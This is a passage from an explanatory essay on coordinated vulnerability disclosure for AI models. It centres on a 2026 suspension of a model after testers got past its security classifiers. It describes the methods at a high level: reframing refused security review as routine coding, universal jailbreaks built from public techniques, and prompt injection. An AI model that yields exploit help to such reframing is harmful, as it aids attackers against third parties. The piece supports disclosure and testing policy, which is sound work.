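# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and testing rules for AI models that can hack

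## Coordinated disclosure in software, and what differs for AI models

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. It developed for ordinary software, where outsiders regularly find flaws that a company's own engineers missed. Companies that build AI models now need a similar practice. The strongest models can find weaknesses in computer systems and write the code to exploit them, so the companies add safeguards meant to stop criminals from using the models this way. Outside researchers keep finding ways around those safeguards.

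A researcher who looks for ways past a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use and lose the account needed for the work. Reporting such a flaw can also have far greater consequences than reporting a normal software bug. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged flaw of this kind. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported such flaws, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, recount the case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). They want AI companies to adopt the disclosure system that software already has, though how far that can work depends on the system's details.

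### How a software flaw moves from discovery to publication

A software case involves up to five parties. The finder discovers the flaw. A reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor, which makes or maintains the product. The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, has to install the fix. If the case needs one, a coordinator joins as a neutral body that passes information between the others. These roles come from CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. CERT/CC is a coordinator based at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and according to its *CERT Guide to CVD* it has done this work since its founding in 1988. Its staff say the parties repeatedly ask what to do with what they know and who else needs to know it, and the case ends when they have nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

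Good preparation starts with a vulnerability disclosure policy, which the vendor publishes before anyone finds a flaw. The policy states which systems outsiders may test, what methods they may use, and where to send the results. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It recommends the widest possible scope for testing, because arbitrary limits don't restrain attackers.

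The finder then sends a private report that summarizes the flaw and usually includes a proof of concept, which is code showing that an attacker could exploit it. CISA advises vendors to acknowledge a report within two or three business days, and to keep the reporting channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook or undervalue reports. This advice draws on the agency's own experience. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nobody answered nine notification emails, and CISA learned of the problem on May 15, 2026, when a journalist called, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). CISA has since admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

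Next, the vendor's engineers or the coordinator's analysts try to confirm the flaw by reproducing it. Some reports fail at this step because they give too little detail, and others describe a problem the vendor already knows about.

A confirmed flaw gets a severity score, normally under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams. The base score reflects the flaw itself, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack requires a login, and how much damage follows. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* sets a scale from 0 to 10 and has assessors start by assuming the worst about current threats and the customer's setup, then adjust as they learn more. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) treats 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and 7.0 and above as high or worse.

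The order in which to fix flaws depends on more than their scores. In June 2026, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA ordered US federal agencies to rank their patching by four tests: whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and whether it gives them control of the system. Agencies have three days to patch a flaw that meets all four. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws had the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

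The vendor meanwhile develops a fix, which may be a patch or a configuration change. CISA recommends looking for other flaws of the same type and sending the fix to the finder before release, since the finder knows best whether it works. All this happens under embargo, an agreed period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw from the public. An embargo is more likely to leak the longer it lasts and the more people it includes, and someone else may discover the flaw independently. CERT/CC advises publishing sooner if attackers start to exploit the flaw.

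Before publication, the flaw also needs an identifier. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which the non-profit MITRE manages, gives each publicly known flaw a number so that a vendor and a hospital in different countries can be sure they mean the same flaw. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. They issued 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable stressed that a CVE record identifies a flaw but does not establish whether anyone should fix it first.

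The vendor then publishes an advisory with the CVE number, the affected versions, the root cause, the severity and the remedy, and credits the finder if the finder agrees. Where CISA acts as coordinator, it aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and the reporter, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Deployers can then install the fix, but many are slow to do so. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to Verizon figures that CyberScoop cites.

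Two international standards divide this work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports from outside and publish remedies (ISO, 2018). ISO/IEC 30111 covers what happens inside the company between those steps, and the contents list in *EN ISO/IEC 30111:2020* (CEN, 2020) runs from preparation and receipt through verification and remediation to release and the period after it. An ISO working group is now drafting a new edition of 30111 that covers both handling and disclosure. The draft addresses "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities" rather than just vendors, which better fits cases with several companies and a coordinator. The standards are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the EU to maintain a disclosure policy.

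Some vendors add a bug bounty to their disclosure policy, paying finders for valid reports rather than only promising to review them. CISA suggests that vendors consider bounties but warns against programs whose non-disclosure agreements prevent coordinated disclosure.

### A compromise between full publication and secrecy

Coordinated disclosure grew out of disagreement between vendors and researchers. Some researchers favored publishing every flaw immediately, arguing that users had a right to know and that embarrassment made vendors act. But attackers read the same posts, and CERT/CC objects that announcing a problem without a remedy can give them the advantage until one arrives. Vendors tended to prefer silence. However, a vendor with no deadline can put off the work, and one that fixes a flaw without mentioning it gives customers no reason to update quickly. CISA still advises against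 such silent fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call CVD a "hard-won compromise" after a long dispute between finders and vendors. The finder gives up immediate publication, and the vendor gives up the power to suppress the finding. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) dates established practice back about 30 years, with CVE numbers introduced in 1999 and CVSS in the mid-2000s. CISA complains that companies, open-source projects and government agencies still sometimes respond to unsolicited reports with "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", which drives away people who were trying to help.

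The bargain depends on the finder being able to publish eventually. A vendor that ignores a report knows the flaw will come out anyway. If a company can stop the finder from ever publishing, or from testing in the first place, it is under much less pressure to fix flaws.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers, the companies that build and serve the models, use several at once. They train the model to refuse certain requests. Many also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A classifier can block an answer that the main model would give, and the developer can update it separately from the main model.

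A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work only for a single narrow task, but a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior, so an attacker does not need a new trick for every question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, all built by combining simple techniques that were already public. The other two models held up better. They also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks.

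### Three different things that people call vulnerabilities

The word "vulnerability" has three meanings in AI security, and a report filed under the wrong one is likely to reach people who cannot act on it.

A **security flaw in an AI product** is an ordinary software flaw in a product that contains a model. A record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* concerns prompt injection in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and build code. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the model will read, and the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction. The GitLab record follows the usual format, listing the affected version numbers and crediting a finder who came through the company's bug bounty. Existing disclosure processes handle such flaws fairly well. CVE Board minutes describe a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVE numbers. The working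 group behind it thinks that most problems arise in the applications around models and few in the models themselves.

The public record still has gaps. OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products, but generally does so only for software that it distributes to users (OpenAI, 2025). Most of what OpenAI sells runs on its own servers, where a flaw will usually get no CVE number.

In a jailbreak, the software works as built but the safeguards fail. The CVE definition that Cattell and colleagues quote requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, meaning that someone reads data they should not see, alters it, or knocks the system out. A jailbroken model can help someone attack a third party without leaking data or malfunctioning. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected behavior outside a model's stated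 purpose and scope.

Most companies have followed the narrow definition. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and sends them to separate channels. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of the AI vendors surveyed had no disclosure channel. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaking in 27%. The survey is a year old and gives little information about how any one company treats a report, but the gap between those two figures closely matches the difference in definitions.

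**An AI model may find a flaw in someone else's software.** The flaw may be in a web browser or a water utility's control software, and the party that has to fix it may have no connection with the AI developer. The usual disclosure steps apply, with a human checking the model's claim before it is reported. The CVE Program has designed a trial role for AI companies that find such flaws. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, human validation and notice to the supplier before publication. The main difficulty is that models can produce reports faster than people can check them.

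One piece of work can involve more than one of these. Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a model, and the jailbroken model then finds a vulnerability in a popular mail server. The researcher should report the jailbreak to the AI developer and the vulnerability to the mail server's maintainers, under separate embargoes. The two problems also need different kinds of fix. The AI developer doesn't need the details of the vulnerability, and perhaps shouldn't have them until there is a patch.

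### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Outside testers depend more on the developer's permission when they test AI models than when they test ordinary software. A finder who suspects a flaw in a word processor can often install a copy and attack it on their own computer. The most capable AI models mostly run on their developers' servers, so every test goes through an account that the developer controls. Probing for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and a safe harbor (a promise not to sue, report or ban someone whose testing follows stated rules) may not apply if the security program excludes jailbreaks. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of a proposal by 34 authors, adds that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly,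 covers much normal testing.

Copying a standard software policy would not solve this. CISA gives repeated access to a system as an example of conduct that a vendor may prohibit, and it advises letting researchers exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm that it exists. But testing a jailbreak requires many prompts, and the confirmation is often the harmful answer itself.

Many prompts are necessary because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. A model can respond differently to the same request, and Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack the distinct exploited and non-exploited states that software has. If a jailbreak succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing and closing the report as invalid. The engineer needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work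 at least once. An attacker who repeats the request up to 20 times has a 64% chance of success. So a low success rate makes a jailbreak harder to confirm without making it safe. Longpre and Appel want reports on a model's answers to state how often the bad output appears, which would at least let the engineer estimate how many attempts to make.

Developers also have to decide which errors count as reportable flaws, since people expect a model to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly worthless, while a report describing an easy way to get any email through is valuable. They add that some errors are unacceptable even once. Detailed help with a weapon would plausibly qualify, but a clumsy paragraph about a well-known hacking tool would not. Developers have to draw the line between these extremes, usually case by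 case.

Jailbreaks can also work on more than one model. Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar systems. Software has a similar problem when many products share a component, and coordinators have experience with cases that involve many vendors. But software vendors can check their code for the shared component. Someone who finds a jailbreak has to try it on each model to learn where it works, and each trial may violate another company's terms.

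Fixes also differ between software and AI models. In the GitLab case, customers could tell from the version numbers whether they needed to update. Cattell and colleagues explain that fixing a problem in a model may require retraining, a change of architecture or even a new definition of what the model is for. Google has declined to run disclosure programs for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and point to methods that let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions seem partly right, because a developer may be able to block a reported method quickly but still have no assurance that a close variant won't work.

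The developer of a hosted model can fix it for every user at once by changing its own servers, which is a large advantage over software that deployers can take weeks to patch. But outsiders cannot see what changed or reproduce the original problem afterward, and users often do not know which version they are using. A finder therefore needs good records from before the fix to show that a jailbreak was real or that the fix was only partial. Developers cannot fix a model this way once they have released its weights for download, because existing copies stay as they are.

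Dual use is the hardest difference to write rules for, because the same output can serve attack and defense. A memory error in a web browser has no legitimate use, so everyone can agree that it should be fixed. A model's explanation of how to exploit a web server is useful both to an attacker and to the server's owner, who may need it to check that a patch works. At the CVE Program's forum, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked finders to send open-source maintainers a proof of concept, tests and, if possible, a patch. A safeguard that stops a model from writing exploit code therefore blocks part of what a good report should contain. Testers may not be able to tell from the text of an answer alone whether a safeguard has failed, because that can depend on who asked, for what system, and how much the answer adds to tools that anyone can already download.

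### Account bans and model suspensions

People use "ban" for two very different sanctions. In an account ban, a developer removes one user's access. In a model suspension, such as that of Claude Fable 5, the developer withdraws a whole model from its users, either by its own decision or because a government orders it to.

Banning the account of someone who finds a jailbreak does not fix the jailbreak. Others who know the method can still use it, and the banned person is the one who might have explained it. In CERT/CC's division of labor, the reporter also confirms that the fix works, which a finder without an account cannot do. If the finder uses the model for other work, the ban can disrupt much more than the research that led to it.

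Suspending a model stops the jailbreak, but it also stops everything else people were doing with the model. Defenders who relied on it to check their own systems lose access on the same day as the attackers. CERT/CC's phases of disclosure don't include suspending the product. A vendor generally can't recall a program that is already on a million computers, so the process assumes that people will keep using the flawed product while it is repaired. The developer of a hosted model, however, can switch it off in minutes, and a government can order the developer to do so.

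The two sanctions also discourage different parties. A finder who fears an account ban may decide not to test, or to test and keep quiet. The threat of a suspension mainly affects the developer, which may put its own product at risk by confirming a serious report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers already have a reason to understate severity, since admitting a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. The prospect of losing the whole model to a government order can only strengthen that reason.

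## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organizations that use Anthropic's models for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had safety classifiers that blocked most security work. In April, Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from general release because it could cause serious damage if misused, according to POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). By that reasoning, releasing Fable to the public was safe only if its safeguards worked.

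Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. But Xander Davies, who leads AISI's testers, wrote on launch day that they had made "substantial progress" toward one. Within hours they had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days it sometimes worked on multi-step tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

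### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also tested Fable 5 in its first days, and its researchers found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The finding reached the government on Thursday, June 11, but sources disagree about how. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback.

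At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday, June 12, officials met to discuss the model. One of them told POLITICO that they had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with administration officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model.

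A senior White House official described the controls that followed as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House had simply set a 90-minute deadline. An Anthropic source told Axios that the call setting the deadline came at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and included no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department relied on export-control law, and legal experts have questioned whether that law fits publicly accessible AI models.

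The directive did not bar US citizens from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse, but two days later POLITICO reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one organization at a time. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. Fable 5 had been available to the public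 for three days before the suspension, which lasted nearly three weeks.

### What the bypass produced

Fable 5 refused to review some code for security, but it identified flaws in the same code when Amazon's researchers presented the task as ordinary programming work. In one case it also produced a proof of concept. Some of the code was open-source software with flaws that already had CVE numbers, and the rest was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and reported these details in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

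Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. In its June 30 post, it reported that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the same proof of concept, including those three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so if the result is right, this part of Amazon's finding gave attackers almost nothing new.

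The comparison relies on Anthropic's own account, and the company had a great deal to gain from the result. It did not report how many attempts each model needed. The test also used known and planted flaws, which are useful for checking whether a safeguard holds because the tester already knows the right answers, but they provide little evidence of how much the same bypass would help with harder work. Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, broadly agrees. He told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that Fable could not find all the security bugs in the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Amazon did not claim it could.

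Anthropic explains the safeguard's failure in terms of which requests its classifiers block. They block clearly harmful requests, such as asking for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking the model to find vulnerabilities. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It classes the Amazon bypass as a minor jailbreak that got requests within the margin past the classifiers, but not the harmful requests the margin is meant to stop.

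This is a reasonable way to design a safeguard, but it makes bypasses harder to discuss. A tester who gets an answer that the classifier was set to block has shown that the classifier failed. Whether that failure is dangerous depends on where the answer falls in Anthropic's scheme, and an outside tester cannot see the scheme's boundaries.

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. This is the company's own figure, and it covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variants of it. An attacker who keeps trying may still get an answer, but each success would come with about 99 blocked requests that Anthropic's monitoring could notice.

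Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In a July post, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense. She added that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, so they cannot avoid the false alarms.

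Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government acted against the model. However, strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

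### Three accounts of the same finding

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on June 13. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separated Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks rejected the idea that the finding was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of the post, where Sacks says he is giving what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government. His account is therefore secondhand, but the officials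 who spoke to POLITICO also said that Amodei would not take the model down.

Anthropic maintained that officials had misunderstood a narrow finding. In its June 12 statement, it described the flaws in the demonstration as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new one. The company also said it had received no report of even a non-universal jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's post about malicious answers, unless AISI had not yet shared those results or Anthropic judged them harmless.

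The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the flaw. Training and testing the new classifier was part of more than two weeks of work with the government, so a demand to fix the problem in 90 minutes was in practice a demand to take the model offline. But the complaint that officials gave no details is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It could have paused Fable for a few days while both sides compared their evidence. That would have disrupted its customers, but less than the eventual suspension did.

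Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied in a June post that the behavior in the paper counts as a bypass at all. She co-wrote both ISO standards on vulnerability disclosure and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She considers the behavior routine defensive work, because defenders need a model to repair a bug, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm that it works. She also warned that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defense.

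Anthropic had sent her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, so her account is valuable, but apparently no other outside expert can check it. Her involvement did not calm the dispute. Administration officials cast her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

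Moussouris seems to overstate her case on whether this was a jailbreak. Fable refused a request in one form and carried it out in another, which people normally call a jailbreak, even if the result was useful to defenders. Her stronger argument is that the result was not worth blocking.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic and Moussouris asked whether Fable's answers went beyond what other models offer. Officials were more concerned with the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it doesn't help Anthropic that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, since breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards would release a weaker model. But the official's argument also requires evidence that the same bypass, or one close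 to it, would unlock what only Mythos can do, and the officials quoted by POLITICO and Axios did not offer any.

The government may also have had other reasons. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. By then Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organizations that were not on the government's approved list of 111. The company was also suing the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons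 and mass surveillance. Sacks denied that this earlier conflict played any part. If worries about access to Mythos did play a part, better safeguards on Fable could have addressed only some of the government's concerns.

### The open letter and the case for acting quickly

On Sunday, June 14, Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had 54 signatories when Poireault (2026) described it in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, and nearly 150 within days. The signatories, who included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and Zoom's head of information security, asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks.

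The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but argued that they "are not uniquely good" at it. Spotting insecure code is a basic function of any coding assistant, they wrote, and GPT-5.5, earlier Claude models and Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed the White House. They argued that the suspension therefore took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still use many others. This argument is persuasive about the reported bypass, but the letter adds less independent evidence than its list of names suggests because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues signed without having read the paper. They could speak with authority about what security teams need from a model, but they relied on others for what Amazon had found.

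The case for moving fast rests partly on Anthropic's own warnings. Officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled when he would not take the model down over a known weakness, as one of them told POLITICO. Friendly testers had found a bypass within two days of launch, so attackers might have found it too. AISI's results suggested that a broader jailbreak might be close. Anthropic could also switch Fable back on if the alarm proved false, but nobody could take back exploits that attackers had built with it in the meantime.

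That reasoning supports a short pause while experts check the evidence, but gives less support to a suspension of nearly three weeks, or to cutting off Mythos 5, whose users already had access to most of what the bypass was supposed to unlock. The suspension also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research, according to SiliconANGLE. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict such models, told CyberScoop that these decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards" (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

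### Missing steps in the disclosure process

Amazon took the first step of ordinary disclosure by reporting its finding privately to Anthropic. The process broke down soon afterward, when the finding reached the White House before the two companies had agreed on how long a fix should take. CISA, a government agency, also coordinates software cases, but the officials here could shut the product down, and no neutral body mediated between them and Anthropic. A June 2 executive order had called for a clearinghouse that might have filled this role, but the government was still setting it up.

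The NSA also looked at Amazon's findings and Anthropic looked at the report, but they reviewed the evidence together only after the government had acted and the models were offline. They had no common severity scale, so Anthropic could call the finding narrow while officials called it a national security threat. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has opened a program for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

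Ordinary disclosure would also have involved the other affected companies. If Anthropic's tests are right, models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI could produce the same results, and a coordinator would have asked both companies whether they considered this a flaw. The Commerce Department's directive applied only to Anthropic.

The last missing step was publication of a full advisory. Amazon's paper was still private when TechCrunch reported on the protest in *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). The public instead got Anthropic's description of its own fix and Moussouris's summary of the paper. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

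## Legal protection for people who test AI models in good faith

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its researchers could take their finding about Fable 5 straight to the company. An independent researcher who typed the same requests would not have had that connection. That person could be subject to US computer-crime and copyright law, the contract every user accepts and, in Britain, the Computer Misuse Act, though some of these fit prompting a hosted model much better than others.

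### Computer-crime law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that an AI developer could sue a researcher for using a model in a way the developer did not intend, though it adds that the legal analysis is complicated.

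The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. He had permission to use the database for police work, and the government argued that using it for anything else was a crime. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

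Under that test, ordinary jailbreak testing seems to fall outside the CFAA. The researcher has an account and, like every other user, sends prompts and gets text back. The developer may forbid jailbreak testing, but Van Buren's department also forbade the purpose for which he used his access. A developer could argue that the researcher got past a barrier, the safety classifier, but the classifier doesn't guard a stored file, and the answer did not exist until the model wrote it. The question is not settled, because the Court left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a computer off limits. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's test prompts amounted to hacking ChatGPT.

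Tests carry more legal risk when they reach stored data without permission, such as when prompts lead a model to reveal another customer's conversations or open files on the developer's server. Testing after a ban is also riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. A banned researcher who opens a second account could face a similar claim.

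In 2022, the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. Its definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, covers people who access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". They must also try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly for security or safety. It is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks, because AI companies disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other firms, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A researcher who gets a model to write exploit code has a fair claim to be doing security research, and a stronger one than someone who tests it for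 biased answers. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### Copyright law and the 2024 ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Security researchers asked for an exemption because they found the ban an obstacle to their work, and they now have one. It covers software on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer if the owner or operator authorizes the work. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so anyone who needed this exemption to test one would first need the developer's permission.

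Most jailbreak testers probably don't need an exemption from the ban on bypassing copyright protections. A jailbreak normally leads the model to write a new answer rather than unlocking a protected work. The ban more plausibly applies if a tester gets around a safeguard to extract copyrighted training text or the developer's own code.

A petitioner asked in 2023 for a separate exemption to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice, refused it in October 2024. The office accepted that the research was important but concluded that an exemption would not remove the obstacles, because they came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. This reasoning gives researchers some comfort, though no guarantee, because the office saw accounts and terms of service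 as the real problem. The next decisions are due in 2027.

### Breach of contract

Contract law is the area of law that best fits prompting a model. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and much other testing. A researcher who knowingly breaks those terms has breached the contract, whatever the motive.

Suing over a few hundred prompts would be awkward for a developer, because it would have to show that the prompts cost it money and it would be suing someone who had reported a flaw. It can close the person's account without going to court. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how well founded each suspension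 was.

The fear of losing an account also affects what people study. Longpre et al. report, based on conversations with colleagues, that some researchers wait to see what happens to others before they start, choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or share results only with close contacts. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who was deterred completely, so it may understate the problem.

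Researchers can avoid the account problem by testing models whose weights they can download. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much testing at the time focused on Meta's Llama 2. Researchers can't do this with hosted models like Fable 5.

### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

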